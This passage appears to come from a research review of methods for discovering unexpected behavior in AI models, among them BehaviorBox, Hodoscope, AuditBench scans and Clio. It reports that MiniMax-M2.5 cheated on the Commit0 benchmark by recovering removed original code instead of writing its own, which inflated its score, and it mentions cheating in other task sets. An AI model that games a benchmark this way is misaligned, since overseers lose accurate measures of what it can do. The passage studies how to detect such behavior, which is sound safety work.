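BehaviorBox requires the same compromise that Domino makes with γ, its weight on labels and predictions. When the two probabilities make up too much of the input, features group words by probability regardless of meaning. When the probabilities made up 90% of the input's total magnitude, 60.5% of features were never active, compared with 4.5% at the chosen 70%. Tjuatja and Neubig found no consistent pattern for other settings, and different random starting points produced partly different features. They suggest combining the features from several runs.

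Hodoscope is a partial exception to the prediction, which has held for AuditBench's tools and BehaviorBox. The researchers adjusted its summary-writing instructions using harmless actions from ImpossibleBench, then changed nothing for the other two sets of tasks, where it still helped people find cheating quickly. Hodoscope may be less sensitive because a person looks at the map and makes the final judgment.

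### Findings that nobody planted

A planted behavior tests whether a method can find something its designers thought of. Finding something unexpected is closer to the purpose of behavior discovery, and there are now several examples of methods doing this.

Zhong and colleagues compared models on Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a project, and noticed a cluster of actions that was unusually common for MiniMax-M2.5. The model was recovering the original code instead of writing its own. After the benchmark's maintainers fixed the flaw that allowed this, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models each lost about 12 points. Nobody had reported the flaw in Commit0 before, but researchers already knew of a similar one in SWE-bench, and it is easier to find a known kind of cheating in another benchmark than to recognize an entirely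 new kind.

The one reproducible behavior from the scan of AuditBench transcripts was less predictable. Some models continued past the end of their answer and wrote the user's reply. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts, almost all from models trained with the method that penalized confessions. The researchers traced it to a bug in the training data, where an average of 11.2% of examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. After they corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3% of responses to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

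Clio found a network of accounts generating keywords for search-engine spam. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a system that checked conversations one at a time would have missed the network. However, this was a discovery about users rather than the model's behavior.

None of these patterns was rare. The invented user replies appeared in a fifth of all transcripts, the spam came from many accounts making nearly the same request, and the cheating on Commit0 accounted for more than half of one model's score. These cases show that the methods can find things nobody was looking for, but not what share of unexpected behaviors they find. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot prove that a behavior is absent.
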